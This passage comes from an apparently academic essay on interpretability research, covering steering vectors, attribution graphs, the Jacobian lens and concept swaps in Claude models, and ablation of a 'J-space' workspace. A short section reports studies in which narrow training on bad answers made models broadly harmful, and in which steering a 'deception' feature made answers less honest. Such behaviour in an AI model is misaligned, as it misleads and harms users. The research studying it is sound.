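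Steering can show that such features affect a model's behaviour, but a change in how a model reasons need not change its conclusions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, built a vector for reflection from SAE features that were active when a small reasoning model re-examined its earlier steps. In their worked example, strengthening the vector made the model check itself more and write more, and suppressing it had the opposite effect, but the model gave the same correct answer every time.

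Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* because they measured accuracy. They compared base models with "thinking" models, which developers train further to write out their reasoning before they answer. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the same team had read model outputs to identify behaviours such as testing an example or backtracking. This time they used a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, to sort the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into categories.

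They did not steer with the SAE's own directions, because an SAE finds directions that explain variance, which may not be the ones that cause behaviour. Instead, they trained a new steering vector for each category in the base model. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the thinking model runs alongside it. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE identifies a category from the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The researchers measured success as

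recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

On grade-school mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Across three benchmarks, recovery averaged 76% for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It was about 11% for the other five, which had learned wholly or partly by imitating written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. They accept that the low figure for the other five models could reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

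Good controls, run on two of the models, show that the gains depend on which vector the hybrid uses. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions of the same size made the hybrid perform worse than the base model alone. The thinking model still helps by signalling where the base model needs a vector.

These vectors drive behaviour that improves reasoning, but they don't encode a step of an inference. A vector for backtracking makes the model more likely to revisit its earlier steps, but it contains no information about which one is wrong, so the base model has to find the mistake itself. The vector could even work entirely by promoting a word such as "wait", without representing anything about the problem. Once the model has written "wait", it has to continue from that word, and the most likely continuation may be a correction.

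### Characters and emotions

Some features appear to both detect a thing and influence behaviour. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that, after training on a narrow set of bad answers, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found "persona" features, which are tied to kinds of character. One is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes a model's own answers more harmful. Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion representations similarly describes features that are tied to emotions in text and also shape the model's behaviour.

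This overlap makes sense for a network trained to continue text. Recognising that a speaker in a novel is a villain helps the network predict the speaker's next line. When the network writes its own reply, the same feature can make a villain's line more likely. Detection and influence are then parts of the same process, which supports part of premise 2.

If a model reasons with a feature, the effect of strengthening that feature should depend on the question. Suppose a story says that Mara is angry and accepts an apology only when she is calm. A second version says that she accepts one only when she is angry. If the model uses its anger feature to infer what Mara will do, strengthening the feature should make "she refuses" more likely in the first version and "she accepts" more likely in the second. A general push towards hostile language would favour "she refuses" in both. Showing that a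 feature makes a model's replies angrier or more harmful does not distinguish inference from this general push.

The same applies to a feature labelled "deception". If strengthening it makes a model's answers less honest, the feature influences dishonest behaviour, but the model may not be using it to work out what someone else would believe. This influence can still matter a great deal for safety, because it could change the model's goal while other features support the reasoning about how to achieve it.

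### Features and the units of computation

Sorting features by role assumes that the network computes with them, but a feature that people can interpret may be only a convenient description of the network's activations. Researchers found this when they analysed small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2).

These networks represent each number x by cos(wx) and sin(wx), which give its position on a circle. To add x and y, a network can use the identity

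cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx) cos(wy) − sin(wx) sin(wy)

which requires it to multiply features of x by features of y. But its MLP neurons can only compute weighted sums and set negative results to zero. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* showed, by checking every possible input, that multiplication described the MLP's behaviour well, without explaining how the neurons achieved it. One later hypothesis relied on the identity

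ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

with the neurons approximating each square by straight segments. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* then found a different mechanism. The neurons' outputs together approximate a trigonometric integral, much as thin rectangles add up to the area under a curve.

The labels for the sines and cosines were right all along, but they didn't show which operation the neurons performed. In this case researchers could check their explanation against every input. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so a mistaken account of its computation is much harder to detect.

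An SAE may also divide a representation differently from how the network does. In the rectangular layout of red and blue squares and circles, the network has one variable for colour and one for shape. An SAE with a large dictionary might describe the same activations with four features, one for each combination, because each input would then activate only one feature. On those four inputs, either description could be used to predict the network's answers, and steering with "red square" might work as expected.

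The four features would still be useful for sorting inputs into groups that the network treats alike, but they would be misleading about premise 3. Someone who took them to be the network's own units would conclude that the network needs a new feature to represent a red triangle, when it may already have a colour variable that works for any shape.

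## One concept used by many operations

Premise 3 requires a network to pass a represented concept to whatever operation a task calls for. To test whether it does, researchers need more than a list of SAE features. They can replace one concept with another inside the network and see which answers change. If a model uses a single representation of France for every question about the country, replacing it with the representation of China should change all of the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

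### The step between Dallas and Austin

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". It may have identified the state first, or it may have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by drawing an attribution graph. This is a diagram of how features influence one another on the way from one prompt to one output. Researchers make it in four steps:

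1. They train transcoders, which are networks that imitate the model's MLP layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of copying an activation. Each of its features has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the residual stream.
2. They run the prompt and draw a node for every active feature. Extra "error" nodes stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.
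3. They freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, at its values for this prompt. They do the same for the rescaling that the model applies between layers. The influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the strength of the edge between them is the source feature's activity multiplied by the effect of one unit of that activity on the target.
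4. They group nodes with similar meanings, so that a person can read the graph.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph is only a hypothesis, because transcoders imitate the model's layers imperfectly. If the model uses the Texas step, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues report that they could manipulate this step as well as see it.

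*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how a language model adds. To map the features involved, they recorded each feature's activity on 10,000 prompts of the form "a + b =", with a and b running from 0 to 99. One feature is active when the sum ends in 95. It combines two less precise signals, one for numbers that end in 5 and one for numbers close to 95. Only 95 fits both, so the feature promotes 95 and suppresses nearby numbers.

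Lindsey and colleagues highlight cases in which the model uses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. A text can require a sum without containing a plus sign, as when a timetable gives a departure time and a journey length. This reuse is closer to premise 3 than the Texas example is, because addition isn't tied to one subject. But addition works only on numbers, so in Shea's terms it is more general than a learned link between two facts and less general than a rule of inference.

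### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph describes one prompt at a time, but premise 3 is about what a model can do with a concept in any context. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for directions that have a consistent effect across many contexts. For each token in the model's vocabulary, their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

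#### Averaging the Jacobian

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry records how much one number in the output of a calculation moves when one number in the input moves slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and the output is the stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers calculate this table on 1,000 samples of ordinary text and take the average:

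J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over samples, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. A signal for "spider" makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but not in a text about gardening or comic books. If the signal makes the model more likely to produce the word "spider" in many different contexts, that effect remains after averaging.

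#### Reading an activation

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by the averaged Jacobian, rescale it as the model normally would, and apply the model's final matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The logit lens, which Arad and colleagues used to sort features by role, is the same formula without J_ℓ. It assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which is less accurate for earlier layers.

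*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the difference on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of the model's 34, then gave words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This small check supports the readout on a model from another company, but it didn't include a swap.

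#### Defining the J-space

Each token's direction v is one row of W_U J_ℓ. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some mixture of these directions can reproduce any activation at all. To make the idea useful, Gurnee and colleagues allow only sparse mixtures without negative amounts:

h_J = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

The value of k is usually 25 or less. The J-space is the set of all activations that have this form. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component. The J-space is not a vector space, because when k is 25, the sum of two points in it may need 50 directions and so fall outside it.

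To set the limit of 25, the researchers kept adding directions to the mixture until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 directions. Together, those directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random ones explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

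#### Swapping two concepts

To exchange one concept for another, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t], where s is the source concept and t the target. They then compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two amounts, c, that best account for h, and σ exchanges them.

Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 2). This activation contains 3 units of spider, 0.5 of ant, and 2 of a third direction unrelated to both. Swapping the spider and ant amounts gives (2.3, 2.4, 2), with the third number unchanged. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions overlap. Measuring how far the original activation points towards "ant" would give 2.3 instead of 0.5, mostly because of the spider component.

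The swap doesn't change any part of the activation at right angles to both directions, but it can alter other concepts whose directions overlap with these two.

### From eight legs to six

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The prompt still described an animal that spins webs, so the later computation that retrieves the number of legs evidently used the altered representation.

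The intermediate concept can be in a different language from the answer. When the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answers with the Chinese word for "big", but the English words "big" and "bigger" appear in its middle layers. Swapping those words for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions. They replaced each true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success when the answer matching the replacement became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

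#### Could the spider vector contain the eight?

The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", since the two words often occur together. Swapping in "ant" might then add a little "6" directly, without any later computation about legs. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If swapping the concept worked only by adding the answer directly, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. Concept swaps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer.

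This control makes a hidden answer unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it can't exclude a small contribution. An experiment on arithmetic provides stronger evidence. Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "(4+17)*2+7=", which equals 49. Gurnee and colleagues drew an attribution graph with J-lens directions as its nodes. The graph showed nodes for 21, "doubled", 42 and 49, which they then changed one at a time.

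| Swap | Calculation still to do | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Replacing one intermediate result with 63 led to 70, while replacing the other with 63 led to 133. A final answer hidden in the vector for 63 can't easily explain both outcomes. The model seems to have applied the remaining steps of the calculation to 63 in each case.

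Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and the researchers infer that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. However, the swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, so the model could also have read those numbers in the layers before the edit. The graph is far from a full account of the calculation, because most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder, not through any named concept.

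#### How much work the J-space part does

The swaps show that J-lens directions can redirect an answer, but another representation of the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. For the China probe, they averaged the model's activations over prompts with different clues implying China and different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts.

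They split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder, and used each part separately for swaps on 90 two-hop questions. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

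In the last condition, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

The method selects the "spider" direction because it promotes the word "spider", which doesn't guarantee that the direction will affect the model's answer about the number of legs. Its large effect on that answer is therefore not circular, and it shows something about which part of a representation the second step of a two-hop question uses. The rest of the representation isn't necessarily unused, since many other tasks don't depend on the J-space.

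### One swap applied to sixteen operations

A two-hop question tests one operation at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also applied the same swap to prompts that ask for different facts about the same thing. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the answer to a question about currency became the yuan.

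The full test used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members and four operations, such as finding a country's capital. Four members make 12 ordered pairs of source and target, so the 16 operations gave 192 trials. The swap made the intended answer the most likely in 76 trials, or 40%. When the researchers doubled the swap's strength, it succeeded in 101 trials, or 53%.

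The average combines very different success rates across categories. At normal strength, 42 of 48 trials with countries succeeded and none of the 48 with number words did. Trials with months succeeded some of the time and those with animals rarely did, for a combined 34 successes in 96 trials. In most failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original word and ranked the intended answer lower.

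Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the J-space before the swap, measured as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens direction. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. Swapping concepts that are only weakly present changes little, which explains the failures but not why number words were weakly present. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions other than those the J-lens assigns to words like "three". The arithmetic experiment shows that numbers can sometimes enter the J-space in a form that later steps use, at least when the model has computed them.

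The J-lens also has directions only for single tokens, which excludes many concepts. Gurnee and colleagues made a second kind of direction, for words of any length, by averaging the activations just before a model would naturally produce the word and adjusting for what those activations have in common. The model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing the new direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the two names did not. Some failures with the ordinary J-lens may therefore come from the method and not the model.

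#### Shared representation or general operation

Anthropic infers that Claude doesn't keep a separate copy of the country for each type of question, because if it did, the swap could have changed only one answer. This inference is a little too strong, because the researchers made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, which could have altered several copies at once if they all used the same direction. Even so, the operations must share a format for representing countries, which is a large part of what premise 3 requires.

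The model's weights help explain this sharing. Gurnee and colleagues fed J-lens directions into the next MLP layer one at a time. Layers in the middle of the network responded about ten times as strongly to these directions as to random ones, while their response to directions that single neurons write was about the same as to random ones. They also found attention heads, the units that move information between token positions, that copy J-lens directions especially faithfully. A signal in this format would therefore reach many parts of the network. However, these measurements concern how strongly each part responds, which doesn't establish that the response is correct.

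A shared representation can also be the input to what Shea calls content-specific computations, such as one learned link from China to Beijing and another from China to Asia. The swap would still succeed in that case. *J-Space* reads the 76 successes as evidence that the model reuses the concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. The successes are weaker evidence about the operations, because the model already knew the capital of every country in the test, so no trial required an operation to work on a country new to it. The arithmetic swaps are better evidence about the operations, because a model is much less likely to have a stored link for "63 times 2, plus 7" than for the capital of China.

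### Fruit, sums and an unrelated sentence

One experiment resembles a test of Camp's stimulus independence. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they applied the J-lens at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top word over a range of layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes ranked close behind. Other middle layers showed words for the activity, such as "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

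In a second version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence. At the same fragment, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" across successive layers. None of these words appeared in the copied text.

The citrus result is weaker than it looks, because "orange" may be a lingering response to the words "citrus fruits". According to an appendix, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as reliably as telling the model to focus on it. The difference was also small for arithmetic, so the instruction to focus may add little to what the model would do anyway. Instructions can have some effect, since telling the model that a concept was irrelevant to the task kept its presence in the J-space well below the level produced by a mention alone. Forbidding the model to think about the concept made little difference.

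The model can also represent two things at once, with some loss. When it had to concentrate on both fruit and farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same token, but words for fruit rarely appeared at the same token as the result of a calculation. Adding a concept to the calculation also made the correct result less likely to rank near the top anywhere in the copied sentence, which happened in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This limit would affect reasoning that has to combine several things absent from the text.

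To reason with a concept, a model has to use it as well as hold it. The copying test can't show use, because the copied sentence comes out the same whatever fruit or number is in the J-space, but a test with a rhyming couplet can. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme.

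The model represents "fight" because the task needs a rhyme, and this representation influences a word it chooses before reaching the rhyme. The prompt doesn't contain "fight" or describe one, although soldiers are easily associated with fighting. The example nearly meets the requirement that a model use a concept because it is relevant to a problem, not because the text is about it. However, it is a single worked example, and the concept is a word the model is about to write.

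Stimulus independence can also be studied by telling a model to imagine something false about a text. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They did the same with other properties, such as the tense of a sentence. The instruction raised the J-lens score for the imagined property's name by several standard deviations. They also trained a probe to detect the property itself and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction usually moved this probe's output by less than one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six.

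The model therefore seems to add the imagined property while still representing the real one. Keeping both is useful for counterfactual reasoning, because a system that re-encoded the whole program as Python would lose the information about which language the program was actually written in. The researchers did not test whether the model could draw conclusions from the imagined property.

### New facts that models fail to join

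The number of legs on a spider probably appeared many times in Sonnet 4.5's training data. A harder test of premise 3 uses facts that never appear together in any training text. Suppose a model learns from one text that Ada's husband is Ben, and from another that Ben was born in Oslo. Someone who remembers both facts should be able to work out where Ada's husband was born.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained four language models on invented facts and then asked them two-hop questions, which require combining two of the facts. The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they could not, they scored no better than chance.

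Accuracy can miss slow progress because a model's top answer may stay wrong while the correct one becomes more likely. The researchers therefore also tracked the test loss, which would fall in that case. It stayed at about the level they calculated for randomly chosen answers throughout training. The models had learned the facts and could combine them in writing, but showed no sign of combining them internally.

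The order of the layers may be one reason. Each layer runs only once for each token, so a model has to identify Ben in an earlier layer than the one that retrieves his birthplace. The J-lens shows intermediate results appearing in order in familiar arithmetic. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. When a model learns each fact separately, its training doesn't favour storing the second fact in a layer late enough to use the first. Writing "Ben" avoids the problem because the model can then process the name from the first layer onwards.

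If this explanation is right, a model could represent Ben in the right format and still fail, because the representation forms after the operation that would use it has run. Premise 3 therefore depends on where a network stores its knowledge as well as how it represents a concept.

The four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. They show that a model can answer one-step questions perfectly and reason well in writing, yet be unable to combine the same facts without writing out the steps. The successful swaps on Claude don't contradict this, because they used well-known countries, animals and numbers. An experiment could test both the shared representation and the operations that use it by training a current model on the capital and currency of an invented country, in separate texts, and then swapping that country in for France.

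## The same information in automatic and in flexible tasks

The swaps of France for China showed that questions about a country's capital, language and continent can all use one representation of the country. They didn't show whether a model uses the same representation when it only has to continue a text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this most directly, with two kinds of task that depend on the same information. The model performs automatic tasks, such as continuing a passage, routinely as it predicts text. In flexible tasks, a question determines what the model must do with the information.

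### Spanish swapped for French

The first experiment used eight passages like the Spanish one described at the start. For each task, at the tokens of the question, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens direction for the passage's language with the one for another language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
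|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four questions changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks.

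For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model had compared that sentence with the J-space's record of the surrounding language, swapping the record to French should have hidden the difference. The model still detected the change of language.

The word "Spanish" ranked among the top J-lens words at similar rates in all the tasks, so a researcher who read only the J-space could not have told which tasks used it.

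Detecting a foreign sentence doesn't fit neatly under "automatic", because the model does it in answer to a question and it involves a comparison, which would normally count as reasoning. So the distinction between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't doesn't exactly match the distinction between reasoning and recognition.

The continuation may have stayed the same because the swap changed only the question's tokens. The passage's tokens still carried the information that it was in Spanish, and the model could retrieve it through attention when writing the next word. Each Spanish word in the passage also makes another Spanish word more likely. The two kinds of task might therefore differ in where the model gets information about the language, and not in the kind of representation it uses. Repeating the swap on the passage's tokens would help decide between these explanations.

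### The length of a line

The second experiment did make its swap at every token. It relied on language models' ability to break lines at about the right column when they continue a text with lines of roughly equal width. This requires them to keep track of how many characters a line contains.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven short passages of this kind. It had to continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number written as a word. The swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

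| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the count | At 20 token positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The same pattern held across the passages. Numbers almost never appeared in the J-space when the model only had to wrap lines, and appeared most often when it had to give the first letter. The model never outputs a number in that task, so the numbers can't have been there only because the model was about to say one.

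The swap should have turned 46 into 66, but the model answered 65, which suggests that the J-space holds an approximate count. In a related test with a 40-character line, the readout included 39, 41 and 43 as well as "forty". The first-letter task is even less precise, because every number in the sixties begins with S.

The important finding is that the model wrapped lines accurately with no numbers in the J-space. A general failure of the J-lens can't easily explain their absence, because it found numbers when the model had to report the count. The unchanged line breaks after the swap add little evidence, because swapping numbers that are barely present in the J-space changes little.

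A third comparison found the same effect with grammar. The researchers asked the model for either the next word or its part of speech, then showed it the same passages. When asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the J-lens readout. When the question was about part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The result was similar for past tense. In each case, the model's next-word prediction fit the grammatical property, whether or not the property's name was in the J-space.

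### What eight or eleven passages can show

These are small samples. Suppose a swap succeeds on all n passages. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of success rates compatible with a result, then has a simple lower limit:

lower limit = n / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. The lower bound is 8/11.84, or 68%, for eight successes in eight, and 74% for eleven in eleven. Even a perfect result on eight passages is compatible with a swap that fails almost a third of the time. Likewise, finding no effect on any of eight continuations is compatible with an effect on up to 32% of continuations in general. Asking several questions about each passage doesn't help much, because answers about the same passage are not independent.

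The samples are better at showing that two tasks differ. Both kinds of task used the same passages, so the swap's effects on them can be compared within each passage. If the swap were equally likely to have the larger effect on either task, the chance that it would affect the question more than the continuation in all eight passages would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256.

More passages would make these estimates more precise, but the estimates would still cover only language and line length, both of which text prediction constantly depends on. Researchers would have to test other properties, such as a speaker's mood or the date of an event, to find out whether the division holds for them too.

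### Removing the J-space's strongest contents

In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of the J-space during fourteen tasks. At each token, in each of a range of layers, they ablated the ten most active J-lens directions. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning without stopping it from saying the answer. Light, medium and heavy ablation differed in how many layers they covered.

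Twelve of the tasks, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell into two groups.

| Scores stayed at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | Scores fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Summarising |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
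| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Multi-hop questions |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same grade-school mathematics problems. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

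Ablating the J-space also left most predictions on general text unchanged, and its effect there was much smaller than on multi-hop questions. The exceptions often depended on something the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, the ablated model remained fluent but gave a more generic continuation. Continuing a text is therefore not entirely automatic.

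In a related test, the researchers disabled the attention heads that copy J-space contents between tokens. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Much of the J-space can therefore change without much effect on the model's top prediction.

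### Does the answer format explain the results?

According to the paper, the tasks that survived need only shallow classification, comparison or factual recall, while the others need content that the model has inferred. Two pairs of tasks fit this division badly. Finding the odd one out in "apple, pear, hammer, plum" requires working out what three of the words have in common, and completing "glove is to hand as sock is to" also requires finding a relation between words, but only the first task survived. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both require stored facts, but only one of the two survived.

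The answer format separates the tasks at least as well. In all five tasks that survived, the model chose from a few labels or options or copied words from the prompt, while in the seven that suffered, it had to produce its own answer.

Choosing an answer can be easier than producing one, even if both depend on the same knowledge. Suppose ablation cuts the probability of the right word from 60% to 5%, while a generic word has a probability of 20%. A model that has to produce the answer will give the generic word, but it will still choose correctly among four options if the other three have probabilities of 1% each.

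The ablation method could add to this difference. It spares the likely next tokens, but the J-lens also picks up words that the model may say later. The method therefore usually spares a multiple-choice letter, which tends to be a likely next token when the model answers, but it may remove a rhyme planned for the end of a line in a sonnet.

Answer format can't explain everything, because a written solution to a mathematics problem was less vulnerable than a short answer, even though having to produce many words and numbers should make it more vulnerable. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would be a fairer test of the paper's division.

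In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (responses invited by Anthropic), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe two experiments that keep the format more nearly constant. In one, a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. The model was told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Ablating the direction for the implied country in the earlier layers of the J-space's range barely affected the model's ability to name that country, but made it fail to avoid that country about five times as often when told to name a different one. Ablation in the later layers made the model less likely to name the implied country under both instructions. The model seems to need the earlier representation to hold back an obvious answer but not to give it.

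In the other experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, whenever "violin" came first, "river" came last. In preliminary results, ablation impaired the model when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. In both experiments the affected task was probably also the harder one, so difficulty could explain the results.

### Three ways to represent the same fact

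A model must identify a passage as Spanish both to continue it and to answer "peseta" to a question about it. It might store this fact once and use it for both kinds of task. It might store the fact in two formats, one for each kind of task. Or it might store the fact in the format used for text prediction and make a copy for reasoning when a question requires it.

#### One representation with two readers

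If both computations read the same signal, swapping it should affect both, unless they use it differently. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, presents evidence that computations can use the same signal differently. In a vision transformer, Shu weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units to a change in an image's background. This increased the background's average effect on the choice between one pair of classes and reduced it for another pair, even though both choices came from the same activations. In the language model Qwen2.5, changing how the prompt was presented reversed the average effect of an edit to the relations between entities in the text, although the weights, the edit and the two possible answers stayed the same.

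These effects were tiny, at hundred-thousandths of a unit in the vision model's scores and thousandths in the language model's, but they show that a signal can help one output and hinder another. The J-space's signal for Spanish might also have almost no weight in the continuation task, which would explain why the swap left the continuation in Spanish. In that case, the model must use another signal that the text is Spanish, so a single shared signal can't explain the result.

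#### Two formats

The language experiment fits two formats better, as does an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping in another item's J-space component put that item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Most of the model's representation of soccer therefore has little influence on whether it says "soccer" when asked.

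The paper compares this division to the separate records that Bogdan and Lindsey found for the current and previous character in a text. An analysis of SAE features also supports the division. Only a small fraction of the features aligned with the J-space, and most of the others tracked low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

The strongest evidence for two formats would come from changing each one separately. Swapping the J-space's signal changed the currency but not the language of the continuation. The matching test would change the other signal and check whether the model continues in French but still answers "peseta". Srivastav did only the first half of that test, steering a small model to write in Chinese.

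#### A copy made on demand

The line-length experiment fits this explanation best, because numbers appeared in the J-space only when a question required them. This resembles the redescription that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought neural networks lacked. Redescription takes children years and the result lasts, while the language model seems to repeat it for each prompt.

Unlike line length, the language of a passage ("Spanish") was in the J-space even when the model only had to continue the text. The model may have learned to copy the language there by default because texts often go on to mention a language by name but almost never mention the length of their lines.

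Two formats, with copying from one to the other, therefore explain both experiments better than a single shared representation does. A feature that detects Spanish might contribute to an answer about pesetas only by causing the model to write "Spanish" into the J-space. If so, steering the feature before the copy is made would change both the answer and the language of the output, while steering it afterward would change only the language. The evidence for copying is still indirect, because the model could have produced the count in the J-space by counting the characters again, rather than by copying the count it uses to wrap lines.

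### The global workspace and its critics

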